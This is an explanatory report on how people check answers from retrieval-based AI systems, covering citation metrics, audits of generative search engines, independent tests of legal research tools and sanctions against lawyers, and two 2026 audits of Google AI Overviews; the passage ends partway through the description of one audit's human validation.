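# Human verification of AI systems that answer questions from retrieved sources

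## How a retrieval-based answer is made and what can be checked in it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model then writes an answer from them, usually with links to the documents. The collection the system can search, called its corpus, may be a closed database of court decisions, a hospital's guidelines or the open web. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a research seminar held at Dagstuhl in September 2025, names YouChat and NeevaAI as the first public prototypes for web search, followed by Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Perplexity and Baidu's Ernie. These products return a text with references instead of the list of links that a conventional search engine returns.

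Systems retrieve sources partly to reduce hallucination, which some studies define as any false statement by a model and others as a statement that the supplied documents do not support. A language model working alone draws on its training data and gives the reader nothing to look up. If an answer includes references, a reader can check it, at least in principle. How much the check can establish depends on how the system produced the text and where the references came from. The Dagstuhl participants listed retrieval, the model's reasoning and data quality as separate sources of uncertainty, and they described the evaluation of such systems as still exploratory.

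### From a question to a cited answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of a user who asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". A model turns the question into several related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google calls this step query fan-out. The search system runs these queries against Google's index of the web and ranks the pages it finds. A model then writes a response from information on those pages, and links to supporting pages appear with it.

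Each step can go wrong, starting with the rewriting. If the user had asked for a treatment safe for dogs and the rewritten queries mentioned only herbicides, every later step would work on the wrong question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) catalogues errors in most of the remaining steps, with worked cases. The researchers built a pipeline of the kind that companies commonly use and traced its wrong answers to the step that caused them.

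Some errors arise before anyone asks a question. Developers split documents into passages, or chunks, so that the search can return a paragraph instead of a whole file. In one case, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country" because the split had separated it from the sentence that named the Philippines, so the search ranked it too low to return it.

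Retrieval compares the query with every chunk and returns the closest matches. When the test system was asked about the financing of two companies, it retrieved passages about only one of them and answered only for that one. A second model then usually reorders the retrieved passages, and only the top few are kept. The test system lost a court record at this step when it was asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The search had found Price's sentence of eight years, but the reordering put it below the cut-off, and the system named Torres, with a sentence of four years.

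The writing model can also fail when given the right passages. It can misread them, as when the test system combined facts about two defendants into one wrong sentence. It can answer when it should decline, as when the system concluded that a company had raised no funds in December 2018 from documents that did not mention fundraising that month. It can also invent facts, as when the system reported a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient whose records contained none.

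Leung and colleagues tested their system on 3,108 English questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and a language model graded 832 of the answers, or 27%, as wrong. The researchers checked 406 of these by hand and confirmed 377 as errors. They attributed each error to the earliest step that had failed, which was retrieval in 161 cases, generation in 93, chunking in 77 and reordering in 46. Three quarters of the confirmed errors therefore arose before the model began writing the answer. Their automatic classifier, which labelled all 832, matched the human annotators' choice of step in only 57.8% of cases and chose generation more often than they did. Even so, it classed only 34 errors as invented content, compared with 178 as misread passages.

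Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, almost entirely because the earlier steps produced fewer errors. Errors in the writing step stayed about the same (272 before, 288 after). The researchers had not tuned the first version, so the proportions may differ in a commercial product. Their catalogue also leaves out faults in the corpus, deliberate manipulation, and errors in the last step, attaching citations.

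### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can add citations while it writes an answer or afterwards. In the first approach, the model inserts a marker as it writes each sentence. *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, describes the approach as efficient because it needs only one pass, but dependent on how precisely the model follows formatting instructions. In the second approach, the model drafts an answer without citations, and a separate process looks for sources to attach. This takes more computation but also allows for corrections. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes systems that search for evidence once the answer is finished, then edit the sentences for which they find none.

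A citation can mean different things under the two arrangements, because a page found afterwards may support a sentence even though the model never used it. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) distinguishes finding citations that support a passage from what it calls contributive attribution, which is identifying the sources the passage came from. The second task is much harder for ordinary methods. On a test that scored each sentence's citations from 0 to 100, the paper's own method reached 47.4, while the next best, which simply prompted a language model, reached 7.8. Any supporting page is enough for a reader checking whether a statement has backing, but a developer trying to find out why the system made a mistake needs the page the model used.

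Commercial products can mix the two. According to an earlier version of Google's guidance, *AI features and your website*, the company's models identify further supporting pages while they generate the response. Readers therefore cannot assume that every page linked beside a Google AI summary was a source for its text.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the arrangements on four datasets: ALCE and LongBench-Cite (general questions), REASONS (scientific citations) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). Each dataset comes with reference citations, which a good answer should contain. Coverage is the share of these that appear in the response. Correctness is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's citations that match reference citations and the share of reference citations that the system found. The table gives the results for the most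 elaborate method of each type.

| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, second pass | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37.2% | 74.8% | 20.5% | 42.2% |
| LongBench-Cite | 65.2% | 78.2% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| REASONS | 97.0% | 98.9% | 27.2% | 25.9% |
| FEVER | 27.2% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 76.6% |

On ALCE, the second pass roughly doubled both figures. On FEVER, it retrieved far more of the expected sources but also more wrong ones, and on the other two datasets correctness hardly differed. The two-pass method was also faster on all four datasets, because the competing method added a long chain of reasoning to its single pass. Two annotators from a university library then judged samples of the output. They found every claim backed by its cited evidence in 78% of the two-pass outputs and 69% of the others. Invented citations,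 or citations to sources outside the reference set, appeared in 37% of the two-pass outputs and 41% of the others.

Saxena and colleagues recommend the second pass for high-stakes uses and citation during writing where precision matters most. The evidence for that ranking is limited. Nearly all the runs used one small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and each dataset was designed for only one of the two arrangements, so the researchers had to adapt it to the other. They define coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet the two measures differ widely (for the second pass on ALCE, coverage was 74.8% and recall was 31.8%), so the coverage figures need some caution. The paper's other main conclusion is that retrieval matters more than when the citations are added. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citation during writing from 27% to 77%. On ALCE, however, a second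 pass without retrieval scored 88%, far higher than a second pass with it.

### Four questions for a verifier

Verification means checking a particular answer, claim or source, where a claim is one factual statement small enough to judge on its own. Oversight is broader and includes the ongoing arrangements people use to test, monitor, correct and, if necessary, stop a system and its corpus. A person verifying an answer can check whether the source is reliable, whether retrieval missed something important, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the answer is correct.

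Support is the narrowest of these. A claim is supported if the cited source states or clearly implies it, and a reader can usually check this by comparing the claim with the source. Because the task is so narrow, developers also use automatic checkers, which rate whether a text supports a claim.

That comparison doesn't show whether the source is reliable. The page may be out of date or written to sell something, or someone may have planted it for search systems to find. To judge it, a reader has to look beyond the page to its author, its date and what others have written on the subject. Poor sources are common enough to matter. The 2026 survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a study from the same year in which 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

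Omissions are harder to notice because the missing document is not among the citations. If the answer about Price and Torres had cited the court record for Torres's four years, the citation would have been accurate and the source reliable, but the answer would still have named the wrong man. The system did mention that its documents gave no sentence for Price. Without such a hint, the reader must know the field or run a separate search to notice the omission.

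An answer is correct if it is true, whether or not the source it cites supports it. A verifier who checks only citations will therefore accept some false statements and reject some true ones. For example, they will accept the false statement that the moon landing was staged if it cites a hoax website that makes the same claim. They will reject the true statement that the Pope is Catholic if the cited page gives only the opening hours of the Vatican Museums.

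### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers measure support with two figures, citation recall and citation precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines recall as the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and precision as the share of its citations that support the statement they are attached to. The paper counts every sentence about the external world as a statement, however obvious, because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. It does not count questions to the user or the system's remarks about itself.

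Suppose an answer about the weedy lawn has four statements and five citations. The first and third statements each have one citation, which fully supports the statement. The second says that a treatment kills dandelions and spares grass, and it has two citations, one supporting the claim about dandelions and the other supporting the claim about grass. The fourth cites a page on an unrelated subject. Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 80%.

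The two citations on the second statement count toward precision, although neither page supports the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation when the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone. Precision is (*T*<sub>fs</sub> + *T*<sub>ps</sub>) / *N*, where *T*<sub>fs</sub> is the number of fully supporting citations, *T*<sub>ps</sub> is the number of partly supporting citations that meet this condition, and *N* is the total number of citations in the answer.

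Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A system could get high recall but very low precision by attaching every page on the web to every sentence, or 100% precision but low recall by citing a single sentence accurately and leaving the rest uncited. The researchers therefore combine the two using the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 77% for the lawn answer.

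### The 2023 audit of generative search engines

The same paper was the first large audit of generative search engines, though its results are now out of date. Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat between late February and late March 2023. Each engine received 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four paid annotators judged the answers sentence by sentence. Three annotators independently judged each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time on every kind of judgment.

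| Engine, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Excluding YouChat, which rarely cited anything, raises the first figure to 65% across the other three engines.

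Summaries have often been unclear about what these percentages count. According to a subheading in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from the researchers' own university, half of the engines' responses lack supportive citations. The paper counted sentences, and a single response can contain both supported and unsupported ones. The body of the article refers to statements, but describes about half of them as having no supportive citations, whereas the paper's unsupported half includes sentences with partial support.

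The engine with the least accurate citations also received the best ratings for usefulness. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it can be reproduced from just the four averages in their table. Their explanation is still plausible. Engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but sometimes gave irrelevant answers. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced passages about biological evolution and cited them accurately. Recall also depended on the question, averaging 63.4% on search queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% on the essay topics, for which no web page held a ready answer.

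The audit addressed one of the verifier's four questions, whether the source supports the claim. Liu and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the answers were true. They also did not rate the reliability of the cited pages or look for relevant pages the engines had missed, and they kept only the first response to each query. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) objects that such audits treat one response as a reliable measure of the system, although the cited sources may change when the same query runs again.

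Later figures look better but are not directly comparable. In the largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. They judged each claim separately. Liu and colleagues had judged whole sentences, so a sentence with three claims failed their test if one of the claims lacked support.

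## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal research tools search a more orderly corpus than the open web, which the search engines in the 2023 audit drew on. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated the American market with subscription databases of court decisions, statutes and commentary. Between October 2023 and January 2024, both companies launched AI tools that answer lawyers' questions from these databases.

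American lawyers argue largely from earlier court decisions, so a brief that cites an invented decision misstates the law to the court. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and many similar incidents followed. Vendors of legal research tools presented retrieval from a trusted database as the solution.

### What the vendors promised

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected the vendors' claims and tested three of the products. LexisNexis advertised Lexis+ AI as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations connected to source documents". Taken literally, this means that every linked citation leads to a real document, not that the document supports the sentence beside it or that the answer is true. But the advertisement could be read more broadly, because it also described the responses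 as grounded in authorities that lawyers could rely on with confidence. LexisNexis stated the limit when it released a second version of the tool in 2024: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

Casetext went much further in 2023 by making a promise about the content of every answer. It claimed that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because the company had restricted it to answering from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext that year, wrote that "we avoid" hallucinations in its Westlaw tool and that its checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law", meaning law still in force. In February 2024, one of its executives made the weaker claim that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

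The companies did not agree on what counted as a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only an invented case, statute or regulation, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under the narrowest definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. None of the companies had published test results to support its claims.

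### The first independent test

The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the test. They wrote or adapted 162 and took the other 40 word for word from an existing legal benchmark and a set of bar exam practice questions. Registration prevented them from later selecting the questions on which the tools did badly. They had already tried one question and reworded a few during testing, but leaving out the reworded ones made little difference to the results.

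Eighty questions covered general legal research, including the bar exam questions. Seventy concerned law that differed between jurisdictions or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

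Three graders with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade in 85.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance, was 0.77, which the researchers describe as substantial.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as support for a statement. A true answer could therefore count as hallucinated, such as one that said the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning. An answer that relied on an overruled decision, or on one from the wrong jurisdiction, would also count, even if the decision contained the right words. Accurate answers were correct and properly sourced, though they could be partial. Incomplete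 answers were refusals, irrelevant replies or correct statements without citations.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

The researchers also tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model on which Westlaw's tool appeared to run, without access to any database. It hallucinated more often than each of the three products, so retrieval seemed to help, but part of the difference came about because the products answered fewer questions. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

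These percentages count whole answers, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to fail. This put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers are also a disadvantage for users, who have more statements to check.

### A real case with the opposite meaning

One of the Westlaw errors concerned a loan obtained by fraud. The answer stated that when a lender takes over the property that secured such a loan, this counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money. It cited the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Robers v. United States*.

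The Court had ruled that the phrase in question "refers to the property the banks lost" and "not to the collateral". The lender had lost money, so receiving the house or other security did not return any part of what it had lost. The answer stated the opposite of the holding, which is the point of law a court decides. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and discussed the phrase would have missed the error. To notice it, the lawyer had to read the relevant passage and compare it with the answer.

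Lexis+ AI failed in a similar way when asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It attributed a real case to him. The citation satisfied LexisNexis's literal promise, but the answer was false. A lawyer quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of American public defenders, said that in everyday use the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools also often cited cases that did not stand for the stated principle.

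Each product displayed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answer even though they could not see inside the product. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. A lawyer can find the mistake by reading the relevant case if the tool has misread it, but needs a new search if the tool has retrieved the wrong cases.

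Several answers from Westlaw's tool repeated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Lawyers needed that citation most, because with it they would have seen that the decision had been overruled. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations in a second pass and suppressed any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that testing focus mainly on whether the cited authority permits the claim, given the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. This is stricter than checking whether the claim matches the source's words, and closer to what a judge would want to know.

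### The vendors' objections

The version of the study released in May 2024 did not include Westlaw's main AI tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which left many questions unanswered because it searches only a collection of guides, templates, checklists and articles. Critics called this an unfair test of the company's technology. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran the same questions on Westlaw AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May. The Westlaw tool answered more questions than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

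Both companies disputed the findings. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. A blog that LLRX quotes says the vendors relied on unpublished internal data. A lower internal rate is quite possible, since everyday questions may be easier than those in the study. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and state that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, as the marketing suggested.

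A tool that hallucinated on a third of reasonable legal questions had not avoided hallucinations or reduced them nearly to zero. The results do not disprove LexisNexis's literal promise, because the researchers did not measure how many linked citations led to real documents. However, they mention a separate 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. They did not test Casetext's CoCounsel.

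The 2024 percentages also apply to products that lawyers no longer use in the same form. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers had finished testing the first, and then an assistant called Protégé in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025.

### Later tests

The next large comparison was *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It also asked lawyers at an American firm to answer them within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities for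 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialist products between 78% and 81%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi. The specialist products' citations scored about six points higher than ChatGPT's on average.

Graders gave an answer two of the three accuracy points if it reached the right conclusion despite minor mistakes or omissions, so these scores are not the share of answers free of errors. Magesh and colleagues would have classified an answer with any false statement as hallucinated. An accuracy score of 80% therefore does not show that products had improved on the 65% for Lexis+ AI the year before.

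The comparison with lawyers also needs care because the lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which lost points when they left out something in the model answer. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations. The AI products explained the exceptions in detail and scored at least 80%, while the lawyers gave the basic rule and one weak case and scored 18%. On a question about selling through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers recognized that the wording referred to securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products took it to be about real estate. The lawyers also received fewer zeros overall.

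Vals AI allowed vendors to withdraw before publication, and it had a commercial relationship with at least one participant. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that none of the market leaders appeared. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. The published scores are therefore likely to favour products whose vendors were happy with their results, and they do not cover current Westlaw or LexisNexis tools.

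*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) does cover those two companies, but it tests a different task, comparing the law of all 50 states. The vendors advertised their tools for this task as doing weeks of work in minutes. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables compiled by US Department of Labor attorneys. Westlaw's tool was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

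Westlaw's tool found most of the provisions in the government tables but also reported 596 that were not there. When asked which states could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, for example, it treated child support laws as if they granted this power. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false reports (97) but found only 29% of the provisions. On a sample of 24 questions, half of its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

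Some apparent errors were mistakes in the government tables. Afane and colleagues found at least 135 provisions that the attorneys had missed, but corrected the score only for STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. The same correction would probably have helped Westlaw less. In three sample questions, only 5 of its 47 apparent false reports were correct. If that proportion held across all questions, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by less than four points. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the explanations accompanying the questions.

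The evidence is thin for products so widely used. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that independent evaluations appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that existing studies measure different tasks. No test described here repeats the 2024 questions on the current products, so nobody outside the companies can say how much the products' answers to ordinary research questions have improved.

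### The duty to check

Lawyers must verify what they submit to a court, however reliable their tools are. Most US jurisdictions have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with relevant technology. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise the work of non-lawyers, and legal scholars have applied it to AI tools. The association's ethics committee addressed generative AI directly in Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had also ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

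In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit applied these duties to a lawyer who had used a specialist tool. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with 40 years in practice, was appealing a sentence lengthened for his client's leading role in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

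Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. The *Robers* answer contained the same kind of error. Howe admitted that the AI had generated the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The case shows that a tool from an established legal vendor can attribute false quotations to real sources, but it does not show how often CoCounsel fails on research questions, because here it was drafting a brief.

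The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. It also found that he should not have left supervision of the AI's work to his staff. The opinion cites Formal Opinion 512 on the risks of relying on AI without thought, and Magesh and colleagues' warning that tools from trusted legal providers also carry these risks.

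Most known incidents have involved general chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Courts have punished lawyers for failing to check their filings and for trying to conceal that failure. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she filed an unverified AI-drafted brief and was not forthcoming about it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor for fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The judge would ordinarily have considered a heavier penalty but took into account the damage to the prosecutor's career.

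Some of the errors in these cases involve real decisions rather than invented ones. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes briefs that attributed a sentence about frivolous lawsuits to a real decision about which local market should determine a lawyer's fees.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Thomson Reuters now markets CoCounsel Legal to small firms as a way to "win back the hours you lose to research". Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either verify every statement and citation by hand, which reduces the time saved, or rely on a tool whose risks they do not know. Their study did not time anyone checking answers. Vals AI recorded how long its lawyers took to answer the questions, but not how long a lawyer would need to verify the AI's answers.

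Checking a legal research tool's answers reduces the time it saves but does not necessarily eliminate the saving. A lawyer who researches by hand also has to read a decision before citing it, and a tool can save the time spent finding the decision and drafting the answer. The tool adds work when it makes unnecessary claims, cites irrelevant cases or sends the lawyer in the wrong direction.

Suppose a question takes a lawyer time *M* to answer by hand, checking the tool's answer takes time *c*, and a share *a* of the tool's answers pass the check. If the lawyer has to start again by hand whenever an answer fails, the average time with the tool is *c* + (1 − *a*)*M*. The tool therefore saves time on average when *c* is less than *aM*.

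If a question takes three hours to research by hand, Lexis+ AI would save time at its 2024 accuracy if checking took less than about two hours. The limit would be an hour and a quarter for Westlaw's tool and 36 minutes for Ask Practical Law AI. These limits are somewhat too strict, because a failed answer may still lead to a useful case and a refusal takes no time to check. They also hold only if the lawyer notices every error, and a missed error can cost far more than the original research.

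In surveys of many states' laws, the number of false reports can determine whether it is practical to check them all. Afane and colleagues could check all 181 apparent false reports from STARA, but considered checking Westlaw's 596 prohibitive. STARA took days to complete the full set of questions, while the government's attorneys needed more than six months for their compilation. A slower, more accurate tool can therefore save more time overall than one that finishes in minutes. Missing provisions are harder to catch than false reports. Lexis+ AI gave no sources for the provisions it failed to find, so a lawyer could discover them only by repeating the search.

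Checking may also take more work as models write more. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025. The share of citations that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The newer versions also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. These were general models, so the results may not apply to tools that retrieve from a legal database.

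A program could do part of the checking. The best system that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested, built on GPT-5, detected 84.4% of the errors in a set of legal excerpts. The researchers had planted most of these errors. The system's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 55%. Together, these figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms that a person would still have to investigate.

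When a lawyer doesn't check the output, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to. In *Farris*, Howe spent six hours working on a draft that CoCounsel produced. The judges then had to trace the false quotations, demand an explanation and appoint another lawyer to write the briefs again, while Howe's client waited for a decision on the appeal.

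## Two audits of Google AI Overviews

People who use Google receive AI answers without choosing them, unlike lawyers, who choose their research tools and have a professional duty to check the output. Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by a version of its Gemini model, above the ordinary results of some searches. In July 2025, the company reported that more than 2 billion people were using AI Overviews.

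Two teams audited Google AI Overviews in early 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the cited pages supported 89% of claims, while Oumi, an AI startup, found support for 67%. The two figures measure different things, and neither matches what Google has said about the product.

### What Google says about its overviews

Google's main claim, in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), is that it designed overviews to "only show information that is supported by high-quality results from the web". The company says that overviews therefore generally do not "hallucinate" in the ways that other products built on language models might. It also claims to apply an even higher standard to questions about health and money.

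The company had already made much the same claims in 2024, in a blog post about errors that users found soon after the American launch. One overview had relied on satire about how many rocks a person should eat, and another had repeated a forum suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google explained in the post, *AI Overviews*, that hardly any serious pages discuss eating rocks, so the system had used a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. That article did support what the overview said.

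Google attributed most errors to misread queries, misread pages or a shortage of good pages. It said that in its own tests, the accuracy of overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, the short web page extracts it also shows in search results, but it gave no percentage for either.

Google's advice to users is more cautious. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises people to check important information in more than one place, open the links and ask the question in several ways.

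### The Guardian's health cases

Google says it applies the higher standard to health, among other subjects. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) described an overview that wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying.

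Another overview listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, noticed that the same search produced different summaries from different sources each time. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of its overviews were factual. Google also repeated the comparison with featured snippets.

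About a week later, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google had removed some of the summaries, including one that answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Independent explained that this overview did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a seriously ill person might mistake an abnormal result for a normal one and skip a follow-up appointment. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that this search and a similar one about liver function tests no longer produced an overview.

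Google removed overviews only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority. In its 2024 post, the company had said it makes changes that improve many searches rather than simply fixing queries one by one. It may have made such changes here too, but the changes reporters could see applied to particular wordings.

Gregory's later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that the company also gave too little prominence to warnings that its medical advice might be wrong. These reports don't show how often overviews contain errors, because journalists and charities went looking for bad answers. Measuring the rate requires a large set of searches chosen without regard to whether the answers are correct.

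### How Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected queries that were trending in the United States from 19 Google Trends categories. They entered them through a program that opened a fresh browser each time, so that earlier searches could not affect the results. Of the 55,393 queries they ran, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. Google displayed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

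The overviews cited about eight pages on average. The researchers downloaded the pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single factual claims. The same model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
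| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a flyby without an orbit) | 2.7% |
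| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS (the pages named other sellers) | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the Clear and Vague claims as supported, which gives 89.0%. The remaining 11.0% either conflicted with at least one cited page (4.1%) or could not be found in the cited pages (7.0%). These two figures add up to slightly more than 11.0% because of rounding. In 41.9% of the 7,491 overviews the researchers could check, the cited pages supported every claim. In the median overview, they supported 93.3% of the claims.

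These standards are fairly lenient. In the Oscars example, the reader would have to assume that the 2026 ceremony would finish at the same time as the previous one. If Vague claims counted as unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%. A claim also passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. In the 2023 audit of search engines, Liu and colleagues required support from each sentence's own citations.

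### How reliable the 11% is

A language model both extracted the claims and judged them, so the researchers compared each step with human judgments. Two graduate students, one of them the paper's first author, read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims the model took from them. Only 24 claims broke the extraction rules, and none misrepresented the overview, but the model missed 273 facts, about one in six.

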